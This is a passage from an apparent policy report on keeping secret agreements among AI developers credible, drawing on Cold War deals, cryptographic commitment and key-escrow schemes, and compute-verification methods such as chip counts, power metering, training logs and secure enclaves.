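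At home, Kennedy encouraged the story that he had outwitted Khrushchev by answering his first letter and ignoring his second, according to History News Network. In December 1962 a magazine article quoted an unnamed official accusing Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, of having wanted to trade bases with the Soviets. Correspondence between one of the article's writers and his editor indicates that the official was Kennedy, according to a National Security Archive posting republished by Portside. Stevenson was blamed for privately recommending a trade that Kennedy himself had gone on to make.

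The deal became public gradually. Robert Kennedy's memoir, published in 1969 after his death, revealed that he and Dobrynin had discussed the missiles but denied that there was a deal. Khrushchev said in memoirs published in 1974 that there was one. In January 1989, more than 26 years after the crisis, President Kennedy's former speechwriter Theodore Sorensen admitted at a conference in Moscow that he had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir and removed a "very explicit" reference to the deal. Khrushchev's returned letter became public in the early 1990s. In 2014 the Pentagon was still deleting references to the missiles in Turkey from a document about the crisis, including statements that Khrushchev had made in public, according to the National Security Archive's *Defense Department Deletes Khrushchev's Public Statements about Jupiter Missiles in Turkey* (2014).

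Both sides kept the bargain, but it was easy to keep. Khrushchev himself called the Jupiters obsolete, and Kennedy had wanted to remove them anyway. A, B and C, by contrast, would have to hold back every day for a year while the reward for breaking the limit might grow. The missile deal is good evidence that rivals can rely on a secret promise for a short time when breaking it would bring little benefit, but much weaker evidence that they can rely on one that is hard to keep.

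### A simple model of compliance

A short calculation with invented numbers in arbitrary units illustrates how delay affects the decision to comply. Suppose a party would gain *G* by cheating. Its partner detects the breach with probability *q* and then withdraws cooperation worth *V*. Publication after *T* years exposes the breach with probability *p*, and the person who made the decision then suffers a loss *R*.

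That person cares less about later costs, so each year multiplies the cost by a discount factor *d*. Each year also carries some risk that the person will leave office or change jobs and escape the consequences. The chance of still bearing the cost is *s* a year. The party complies if:

*G* ≤ *qV* + *pR*(*ds*)^*T*

Let *G* = 10, *q* = 0.5, *V* = 12, *p* = 0.8, *R* = 20 and *d* = *s* = 0.9. The expected loss from the partner's reaction is then 0.5 × 12 = 6, which is too small to deter cheating on its own. Immediate publication would add 0.8 × 20 = 16, for a total of 22. Each year of delay reduces the added part by 19 percent, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The total is 16.5 with a two-year delay and about 8 with a ten-year delay. If the delay is longer than about 6.6 years, the expected loss is less than the gain of 10, so the party is better off cheating.

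The parties could instead publish any breach as soon as one of them detects it. The expected loss from cheating would then be *qV* + *qR* = 6 + 10 = 16, whatever the publication date. With these numbers, this trigger deters cheating better than a fixed publication date if that date is more than about 2.2 years away. An agreement can also combine the trigger with a fixed date. Suppose publication on the fixed date would reveal 60 percent of the breaches the partner had missed, which is consistent with *p* = 0.8 overall.

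| Years from breach to publication | Fixed date only | Publication on detection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0 | 16.0 | 22.0 |
| 1 | 19.0 | 16.0 | 20.9 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 16.0 | 19.9 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 16.0 | 18.1 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 16.0 | 16.7 |

The delay is measured from the breach to publication. In the worked example, a company that cheats in month 1 has 23 months until publication, but only 12 if it waits until month 12 to cheat. All else equal, the temptation is therefore greatest at the start. An executive who knows he will leave before month 24, and who doesn't care what happens to the company afterwards, has an *s* of zero for that period, so the fixed date adds nothing to the 6 he could lose through the partner's reaction.

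Critics of audience costs would object that *R* is too high. If it is 5 instead of 20, even immediate publication brings the total only to 10, and any delay makes cheating worthwhile. The parties might do better to raise *V* or the chance of detection. The promise would hold without publication if *V* rose from 12 to 20, or if the chance of detection rose from 50 to about 84 percent.

#### What the model leaves out

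The most important problem is the size of *G*. Breaking an AI limit might bring a few months of extra sales or a permanent lead. A 5 percent chance of a gain worth 1,000 adds 50 to *G*, which is more than the party would lose even if detection and exposure were certain and immediate. Such a lead could also make the penalties ineffective. A developer far ahead of its rivals may no longer need their cooperation, and a government that depends on the developer's systems may hesitate to punish it. The model holds *V* and *R* fixed, but they could collapse when the gain from cheating is largest.

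Fear can push *G* the other way. A developer that believes a larger run could cause a catastrophe must weigh that risk against the profits, and may prefer to comply even if nobody would catch it cheating. It mainly worries that B or C will cheat first and leave it behind. The model has only one decision-maker, so it leaves out this suspicion, which can make honest parties abandon an agreement they all wanted.

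It also leaves out false alarms. If the partner sometimes withdraws cooperation from a party that has complied, compliance becomes less attractive. The result therefore depends as much on how the parties detect cheating and who may declare a breach as on the penalties.

### Other things a party can lose

#### Deposits

A party can hand over something valuable that it will lose if it breaks the agreement. Rulers once exchanged hostages for this purpose. Under the peace of 1748, Britain sent two noblemen to France until it returned Cape Breton Island. Today, parties usually deposit money instead. When the United States and Iran settled their hostage crisis in 1981, Iran agreed to keep at least $500 million in an account for paying American claimants who won before a tribunal. The account paid many awards, but Iran stopped replenishing it in the 1990s, and in 2000 the tribunal found that this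 broke the agreement. Money that someone else already holds is much safer security than a promise to deposit more.

In the model, a deposit *D* that the party forfeits if caught adds *qD* to the expected loss from cheating. Without any publication, the deposit has to be at least (*G* − *qV*)/*q* to deter cheating, which is 8 with the original numbers. If the chance of a permanent lead raises *G* to 60, the deposit has to be at least 108. For frontier developers, which sign computing contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, an adequate deposit might be more than they could set aside.

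A large deposit is also hard to hide from accountants and investors, and a court would not help A collect B's money under an agreement that violated competition law. Two governments would have fewer of these problems. They could deposit chips instead of cash in a third country and keep the right to use them for permitted work, so the deposit would cost less to maintain. But chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so the parties would have to replace them during a long agreement.

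#### Reciprocal access

Each party can give the others benefits that it can later stop providing, such as security warnings, test results or visits to its data centres. This raises *V*, because a cheater loses those benefits. If they include a view of the other side's computing, they also raise *q*. Unlike a deposit, this arrangement doesn't require anyone to hold money or rule on a claim.

Withdrawing access in response to cheating hurts both sides and may not change the cheater's mind. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. Russia didn't return to the treaty's inspections, and both governments knew less about each other's forces than before. The threat of losing access works best when the parties need access about equally. If one party has much better security research than the others,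 losing theirs would hardly trouble it.

#### Small steps

Parties can also set a limit for a short period at a time and renew it only if everyone has complied. Cheating in a single period then brings a smaller gain, but the cheater still loses the benefits of cooperation in all later periods. If the original gain of 10 were spread evenly over five periods, cheating in the first would bring a gain of 2 and an expected loss of 6. This deterrent weakens towards the end, when little cooperation remains to lose. The parties can reduce the problem by deciding on an extension before the final period begins.

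Gradual progress also gives opponents time. The Oslo agreement set a five-year interim period before a final settlement, and Israelis and Palestinians who rejected the compromise used those years to attack it.

Training runs suit this approach better than many other activities because they take time. With the 100,000 chips assumed earlier, a developer would have completed only about a quarter of a 10^27 FLOP run after a month. If A, B and C confirmed their compliance monthly, a cheater would face several checks before finishing its model. Steps would protect the parties less if a smaller run, or a better algorithm, produced a sudden jump in capability, because a party could then gain most of the prize within one period, before the others could cancel the next.

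## Fixing the text so that it can be proved later

Fear of publication can deter a breach only if people will believe that the published text is the one the parties agreed to. Papers get lost, and the people who remember the terms leave office or die. Both happened with the secret agreements on atomic weapons that Britain and the United States made during the Second World War.

### The wartime atomic agreements

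In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb, under the code name "Tube Alloys". They also agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, the two leaders initialled a short memorandum stating that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it.

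Roosevelt kept no minutes of the Hyde Park talks, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. After he died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text of the memorandum, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for one. Churchill enclosed a photograph of it, which a trusted officer had flown from London, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. The American government therefore relied on Britain for the wording of its own promise. A copy later turned up among Roosevelt's papers. It is dated 18 September by hand, but a marginal note on the British copy gives the date as "actually 19th".

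Few people in either government knew the terms. Churchill told the House of Commons that his War Cabinet knew there was an agreement but not what was in it, and that an official had struck the words "Tube Alloys" from the Cabinet record in red ink (Hansard, 1954). Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which severely restricted the sharing of atomic information, even with Britain. Senator Brien McMahon, who led the committee that drafted it, later said publicly that nobody had told his committee about the wartime agreements. Churchill showed him the Quebec text in January 1952 and claimed that McMahon replied, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon [sic] Act."

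McMahon had died by the time Churchill repeated this remark during a party quarrel over who had lost Britain's rights. Other senators reacted very differently to the agreement. By November 1947 Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper knew that it required British consent to use the bomb. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records that the State Department planned to scrap this requirement and remove "any other arrangements which we found embarrassing" from the record. Vandenberg approved and said he would propose conditions on aid to Britain if the plan failed.

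The two governments replaced the Quebec Agreement on 7 January 1948. Britain lost its right of consent and got an exchange of information in nine areas, which in practice was narrower than it wanted, according to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. The public saw the original text only in April 1954, when Churchill published it with President Eisenhower's permission.

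Better proof of the text would have solved only part of this problem. Stimson could have checked the photograph, and nobody could have quietly erased the agreement. But Britain lost its rights mainly because Congress had other priorities and the two governments' interests had changed.

### How a cryptographic commitment works

The parties to a modern agreement can fix its text on the day they sign, without showing it to anyone:

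1. They save the final text as a single computer file.
2. They generate a long random number and attach it to the text.
3. They put the result through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. A common function, SHA3-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters.
4. They publish the hash and keep the text and the random number secret.
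5. When publication is due, they release both. Anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the hash published at the start.

If *m* is the text, *r* the random number and *H* the hash function, the parties publish *h* = *H*(*r*, *m*). Changing a single comma in *m* produces a completely different *h*.

The random number prevents guessing. Suppose D obtained a draft of the agreement with the ceiling and dates left blank. With 450 possible ceilings, 365 start dates and 36 durations, D would have about six million combinations to hash. A laptop could do this in seconds, and a match would reveal the terms. If the parties have added a 256-bit random number, D would also have to guess that number, which is not feasible.

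The commitment must also stop the parties from preparing two texts with the same hash and choosing between them later. Finding such a pair for a 256-bit hash by brute force takes about 2^128 attempts, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second. But researchers sometimes find shortcuts. In 2017 a team produced two different PDF documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function that cryptographers had for years expected to fail.

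*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, is the best treatment of these risks for arms control. It recommends combining several hash functions so that the commitment remains secure if at least one of them does. Each party could then choose a function it trusts. If doubts about the functions arise later, the parties can commit to the same text again with newer ones, as long as they do so before anyone can exploit the weakness.

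Philippe and colleagues also add a second random number from an outsider, which proves that the parties made the commitment after the outsider generated the number. Publishing the commitment proves that they made it no later than the day of publication. Together, the two dates would have shown whether Roosevelt and Churchill fixed their text on the 18th or the 19th.

The file has to be identical each time it is hashed. The British and American copies of the Hyde Park memorandum have different margin notes, so scans of them would have different hashes even though the terms are the same. A drafter should use plain text with no hidden formatting and put every language version in the same file.

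### What a commitment cannot prove

A matching hash shows that the text is old and unaltered. It doesn't show who agreed to it, so each party should publicly sign the hash. Signing also prevents a company from publishing hashes of 20 different promises and later revealing only the one it kept. If A, B and C announce one signed hash as the commitment to their agreement, none of them can substitute another.

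It also does not show that the parties obeyed the text or that they had no other agreement. They can add a sentence declaring that they have made no side agreement. This sentence may be false, but if a side agreement later comes to light, the public will have proof that the parties lied.

An authentic text can still be ambiguous. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Prime Minister Clement Attlee thought this entitled Britain to help with its atomic plants. President Truman replied that the words covered only basic science and that he had signed on that understanding. Similarly, after the Quebec Agreement was published, a member of parliament asked whether it had covered the hydrogen bomb. Churchill's answer, recorded in Hansard, was that he would have applied it to that bomb too, although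 nobody knew in 1943 whether one could be built. A, B and C could have the same kind of dispute over what counts as one training run, so they should define that in the text before they hash it.

A commitment also doesn't force anyone to reveal the text. If every holder deletes the random number, the hash is useless. Parties can refuse, too. After Churchill published the Quebec Agreement, members of parliament asked for the 1948 agreement that had replaced it. He said he would seek the other governments' permission if the opposition wanted it published. According to Hansard, he still hadn't asked them two weeks later.

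### Making refusal ineffective

The parties can encrypt the text and its random number, publish the encrypted file, and arrange for someone to release the key. Thousands of people can then store the file, and only the key, which is short, needs protection.

#### A custodian

The simplest option is to give the key to a notary, bank or law firm with instructions to release it on the agreed date. A custodian can judge whether a trigger event has occurred, and can delay the release if the parties agree. But a single custodian may lose the key, sell it, or obey a court order not to release it.

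#### Splitting the key

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a key among several holders so that any chosen number of them can reconstruct it. For a three-of-five split, the key is the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets another point on the curve. Suppose the key is 7 and the parties pick this curve:

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*²

The five holders get *f*(1) = 12, *f*(2) = 21, *f*(3) = 34, *f*(4) = 51 and *f*(5) = 72. Only one curve of this type passes through any three of these points, so any three holders can work out that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. Two holders cannot, because curves of this type through their two points can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two holders learn nothing about the key from their shares.

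If each holder independently had a 10 percent chance of refusing to release its share or losing it, a single custodian would fail 10 percent of the time, but a three-of-five split would fail less than 1 percent of the time. If each holder also had a 10 percent chance of releasing its share too soon, the risk of early opening would be the same. Requiring only two shares would mean that refusals and losses almost never prevented opening, but it would raise the risk of early opening to about 8 percent. These figures assume that the holders are independent, and five law firms in one city, all subject to the same court, are closer to a single custodian.

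#### Time-lock puzzles

Ronald Rivest, Shamir and David Wagner proposed a method in 1996 that needs no key holder. The creator multiplies two large prime numbers to get *n*, and the solver has to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. After *t* squarings, the result unlocks the key. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so using more computers doesn't help. The creator can use the two primes to calculate the answer almost immediately, but must then destroy them.

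To delay opening by *T* seconds against a computer that does *S* squarings a second, the creator sets *t* = *TS*. A two-year delay at a million squarings a second takes about 63 trillion squarings. But *S* is hard to predict. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle meant to last 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing on an ordinary processor, and a second team with specialised hardware needed only about two months.

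A time-lock puzzle is a bad fit for an agreement that competitors want to read. A machine five times faster than expected would open a 24-month puzzle in less than five months, and a rich developer such as D is the most likely to build one. The text also never opens if nobody runs the computation.

#### Timed-release networks

A newer method relies on a network of independent computers that produce digital signatures on a fixed schedule. The best-known network, drand, is run by a group of universities, companies and other organisations called the League of Entropy. Every few seconds, a large enough group of operators jointly signs the next number in a sequence. Since 2023, users have been able to encrypt a file so that the signature for a chosen future moment unlocks it. The operators don't know the file exists, so a party that wants to suppress it would have to stop the whole network.

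If enough operators conspired, they could produce future signatures early. If the network closed before month 24, nobody could open the file this way. A powerful quantum computer could break both this method and the time-lock puzzle, but not Shamir's split.

| Method | Early opening | Refusal | Loss of the key | Recall or postponement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One custodian | The custodian can do it alone | The custodian can block opening | Fatal unless there is a copy | Possible if the custodian agrees |
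| Three-of-five split | Any three holders can do it | Three holders have to refuse | The parties can lose two shares | Possible if at least three holders agree to wait |
| Time-lock puzzle | A faster computer can do it | Nobody can refuse, but someone has to do the computing | No key to keep | Impossible once the puzzle is public |
| Timed-release network | Enough operators acting together can do it | The operators would have to stop the network | Fatal if the network closes | Impossible once the file is public |

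The puzzle and the network depend only on time, so neither can react to a breach. An agreement with trigger events therefore needs people who hold keys.

### Revealing an agreement in parts

Philippe and colleagues designed an escrow to address a dispute between the United States and North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites before disarmament began. North Korea feared that such a list would provide targets if the talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the whole list at the start and reveal one site at a time.

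North Korea would divide a map of the country into 151,200 points, about a mile apart, and make a separate commitment for each one. Most would contain a message that nothing is there, so the number of commitments wouldn't reveal the number of sites, which outsiders estimate at 100 to 200. A computer would hash the commitments in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash remained. Cryptographers call this structure a hash tree. North Korea would publish only the final hash. To reveal a site, it would release that site's entry and the 18 neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the final one, which disclose nothing about other sites.

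Each entry also has layers, so North Korea could first reveal a site's location and type, then reveal the number of warheads there shortly before an inspection. Inspectors would compare the entry with what they found.

The design also makes omissions risky. If American intelligence suspected an unlisted site, the United States could name the coordinates and ask North Korea to open that entry. If the entry was empty, a special inspection would follow. North Korea would have to decide what to omit before knowing which sites the United States would ask about. This works only if the United States can detect suspicious activity and North Korea lets the inspectors in. Inspectors would learn more if they chose sites at random, although North Korea might insist on choosing the order. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, similarly proposes using a public source of random numbers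 to select missile silos, so that a state could show by satellite that the selected silos were empty, even without a treaty.

Neither proposal appears to have been used in a real agreement. The hash tree would still suit A, B and C, because they want to publish different terms at different times. They could put each clause in a separate entry and publish the number of entries. With eight entries, they could prove to D what the ceiling is by revealing that clause, its random number and three hashes. At month 24 they could publish the terms but withhold the list of data centres, and everyone would see that one entry had not been revealed. But D could show the same proof to anyone else, so A, B and C would still depend on D's promise to keep it confidential.

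### Making sealed court orders accountable

American courts often seal surveillance orders so that suspects don't learn of them, and forbid technology companies to tell the affected users. Outsiders then can't tell how often judges grant such orders or whether investigators stay within them. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park et al., 2018) describes a system meant to fix this without unsealing the orders early.

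When a judge issues an order, the court posts a commitment to it on a public record that nobody can edit. Investigators and companies post commitments to their requests and responses. They can also attach zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true, such as that a request matches an order, without revealing the data. To produce public statistics, the courts jointly run a calculation that keeps each court's figures hidden from the others. People could learn how many orders judges issued in a year without learning about any single case.

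The public record also shows that a sealed document exists, so a citizen or journalist can ask why it is still sealed. If nobody posts an order, the system can't detect that it is missing unless a company or investigator reveals it. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where the team worked, described the system in 2018 as a proof of concept and reported that the team was looking for federal judges to try a prototype. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, an earlier paper by Goldwasser and Park, describes a design for keeping secret laws accountable that can use the Ethereum blockchain as its public record.

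*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) applies commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to an arms limit. Each warhead would have a "passport", and a state could prove that its records complied with the limit while keeping them secret. The proof covers only the records, so someone still has to check that they match the real warheads.

The court system's most useful idea for a confidential AI agreement is the public list. If A, B and C amended their agreement in month 8, they would post a new signed hash that refers to the first. They couldn't later pretend that the amended text was the original, and outsiders would know that something had changed.

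### Five key holders for A, B and C

Suppose A, B and C have obtained the legal protection they need. They choose a three-of-five split, keep one share each, and give the other two to a notary in Geneva and a university archive in Singapore. Having custodians in different countries makes it harder for one court to control both.

On the day of signing, the three companies use a computer with no internet connection, which engineers from each company have already inspected and tested on a dummy text. The computer generates the random number and the encryption key, makes the commitment, encrypts the file and divides the key into shares. The engineers check that any three shares can recover the key, then wipe the computer. The companies publish the encrypted file and sign the hash.

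Each company needs a copy of the terms to obey them. But if each also kept a signed copy or the random number, any one could prove the agreement alone, and splitting the key would only protect against all three refusing. The companies should therefore keep only unsigned copies. A company could then leak the wording but would need two other holders to prove the agreement. Robert Kennedy achieved something similar when he handed back Khrushchev's letter about the missiles in Turkey. The disadvantage is that a company can't immediately threaten to expose the deal with proof if its partner cheats.

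Now suppose that month 24 arrives and B refuses to release its share because it exceeded the ceiling. B has also threatened to sue the notary, who refuses too. A, C and the archive still have three shares, so they open the file, and anyone can check the text against the original hash. Other combinations have different results:

| Who refuses | Who still has shares to release | Result |
|---|---|---|
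| B and the notary | A, C and the archive | The text opens |
| The notary and the archive | A, B and C | The text opens |
| A, B and the notary | C and the archive | The text stays sealed |
| A, B and C | The notary and the archive | The text stays sealed |

The last case is the most worrying, because all three companies may prefer silence if the agreement has become embarrassing. To prevent it, they could publish a second copy of the encrypted file that a timed-release network will unlock at month 24. The five holders would then mainly be needed for early publication after a trigger event, and as a backup if the network had closed. If B broke the limit in month 5, A and C could open the file without B's consent, but only if one custodian, an outsider, agreed that publication was due.

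Once the timed copy is public, the companies can't postpone publication, even for a good reason. They should therefore include only a hash of anything that would still be dangerous to reveal in month 24, such as the location and security of their data centres.

Two governments could keep one share each and give the other three to custodians in neutral countries. The custodians could then publish the text even if both governments refused, and they wouldn't need a timed copy to do it. They could also publish it early without asking either government, and many governments would reject the arrangement for that reason.

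## Checking compliance without revealing the terms

A custodian can release the text after a breach only if someone has found the breach. Whoever looks for breaches will see things that the inspected party wants to hide, such as how it trains its models. If the agreement is sealed, inspectors may also work out its terms from what they are told to look for. Reducing one of these risks can increase the other. For example, limiting an inspector to a single narrow question helps protect the company's secrets but reveals a lot about the agreement.

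### Why states refuse inspection

Two rivals that build up their forces in step often end with the same balance of power as before and less money, yet they seldom agree to avoid this. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat secretly. A state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in, but in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see things that would help their own side in a war.

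In their model, one state may arm secretly while another watches it. Leaving out the discount for later payoffs, the watched state keeps the deal if:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λW* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit of the deal, which a cheater loses when caught. *W* is how much better off the new weapons would leave it than punishment would, and *k* is the cost of trying. A state that can arm faster needs closer monitoring. With invented values of *S* = 5, *W* = 40, *k* = 1 and *λ* = 0.1, *τ* must be at least 56 percent, and raising *λ* alone to 0.12 increases that minimum to 73 percent.

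But closer inspection also reveals more. Beyond some point, the inspecting state gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal, so the other state won't allow that much inspection. A deal is possible only if the inspected state can safely accept enough inspection to deter cheating. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

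Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both hid the programmes and guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

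Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and could be counted by spies and newspapers without permission. They never agreed to limit armies and air forces, because checking those limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed inspecting missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised that their own government couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles allowed narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

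The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused. Rivals may also not want to settle, and Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the question of whether they want to comes before any question about inspection. The Iraqi case is still strong evidence that an innocent party may refuse inspectors, so A, B and C shouldn't treat every refusal as proof of cheating.

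### The same problem in a data centre

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this argument to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. A monitor would want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. From this it could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing and which sites do national security work.

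Even very brief reports leak information if there are enough of them. Regular statements that a laboratory is complying may reveal when it runs experiments, especially to someone who also has satellite images and hiring data. A rival can also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. The worked example should therefore include a date for deleting compliance data, because the parties may want to keep it secret for much longer than the 12-month limit.

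Daley fears a loop in which a government worried about spying restricts access, leaving more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the worry about spying. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, not seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

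A sealed agreement would probably slow this loop, because opponents can't attack a standard of proof they haven't seen. For the same reason, independent experts couldn't point out that the standard was too weak.

Daley proposes what he calls filterability, which means that monitoring equipment should separate information about compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. He accepts that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state.

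### Secret data under a public treaty

Under New START, the United States and Russia shared detailed information with each other and gave the public much less. Every six months, each side sent the other an updated database of its missiles, launchers and bombers. Each could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and counted the warheads on it, which the hosts could cover to hide their design.

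Anyone could still compare the published totals with the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads. If A published its total computing for the year, outsiders would have nothing to compare it with, because the ceiling would still be sealed.

The Russian and American inspectors also knew the limits they were checking. New START is therefore good evidence that rivals can protect their own secrets during inspections, but it offers no evidence that they can hide the terms from the inspectors.

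### Checks that A, B and C could use

#### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Manufacturing records help with the count because very few companies make advanced AI chips. An inventory of chips shows how much computation a company could do, but not what it did.

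Outsiders can already do part of this work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only 15 percent, though it was looking only for large sites. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100-type chips.

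A hidden site just below that size would need more than three years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. One such site couldn't break a 12-month limit, but four of them, with 8,000 chips each, could just about do so if they worked together efficiently. Inspectors would therefore also have to look for groups of smaller sites. This search gets harder as the ceiling gets lower, because smaller sites look like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the monitoring of known ones does.

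#### Measuring power

A meter on the power supply can measure computation without looking at the model, but only roughly, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the voltage. A company could run its declared work unusually efficiently and use the energy it saved for hidden work.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia's older A100 chips and found that a cheating operator could hide work equal to at least 41 percent of the machine's declared capacity. If A has 100,000 of the chips assumed earlier, it can do about 3.2 × 10^27 operations in a year. Hiding 41 percent of that would allow a run of 1.3 × 10^27 operations, which breaks the limit.

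Kimpson and colleagues calculate that the hidden share would fall to about 6 percent if the inspectors could also re-run the declared work and several other restrictions applied. A could then hide only about 2 × 10^26 operations, well below the ceiling. These results assume a perfect meter, and newer chips may behave differently. The results suggest that power readings are a useful supplement to other checks but weak on their own.

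#### Keeping logs

A company can log what each chip does and show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 278 million chip-hours. Company A's 100,000 chips have 876 million available in a year, so it would have to account for at least 68 percent of them. A company with a million chips would have to account for 97 percent, so the largest companies need the most accurate logs.

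A log is useful only if the company can't invent it. During training, the company can save hashes of the model's state at regular intervals. An inspector later picks one interval, reloads the saved state, checks it against the hash and repeats the training steps. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes such a procedure, which runs in protected hardware and tolerates small numerical differences. A company could also leave a run out of the log, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the network cables that records a cluster's traffic for later checks. The device is a schematic design, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates cryptographic proof of training as still needing research and development.

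#### Confidential computing

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts the data it is working on, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The enclave also produces a signed hash of its software, which lets each user confirm what the program will do before sending it anything.

A secure enclave could protect both Company A's secrets and the agreement's terms. Company A would send its training log to the enclave, and the parties would send the sealed limit set by the agreement. The enclave would compare them, report only whether Company A had complied, and delete both. The technician running the enclave would learn neither the company's figure nor the limit.

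Two trials give some idea of how close this is. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran one with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the steps. Each organisation supplied a fake version of its material, which a researcher used to write the test. Both organisations then approved the code, and an enclave with an Nvidia H100 chip ran it on the real material and sent the results to the researcher. The process took 28 minutes, most of it spent agreeing what to run, while the transfer and computation took 71 seconds.

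OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that this trial did not achieve the main aim of protecting both sides' confidential material. Neither organisation put real secrets into the trial, which used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the Institute's tests. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues also warn that larger groups of enclaves might leak information through the timing of their messages.

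A second trial in 2026 did use real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested it with unpublished prompts on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts.

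*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude. In this trial, Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model. Google's services verified the enclave's software, and some of Google's proprietary code could not be inspected. AVERI knowingly accepted this arrangement, but A and B might not accept the same one from C.

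Both trials tested how a finished model answers questions, as an agreement with a capability threshold would require, but neither checked how much computation went into training. Nobody appears to have tried comparing a training log with a sealed ceiling, and that check would still depend on the log being accurate.

#### Interviewing staff

A breach on the scale of 10^27 FLOP would involve many engineers, and inspectors could ask them separately about the largest runs they had worked on. Contradictory answers would help the inspectors decide what to investigate. This method needs no new technology, but its success depends on how many people took part and how loyal they are to the company. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also suggest narrow, non-public programmes through which employees could report violations. The laws described earlier protect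 some employees who report dangers, but employees can't recognise a breach of a ceiling they haven't been told about.

#### Evaluators inside companies

An evaluator who works at a company for months can see plans, budgets and failed experiments that a visiting inspector would miss. But the evaluator may come to depend on the company's goodwill, and usually needs its permission to publish.

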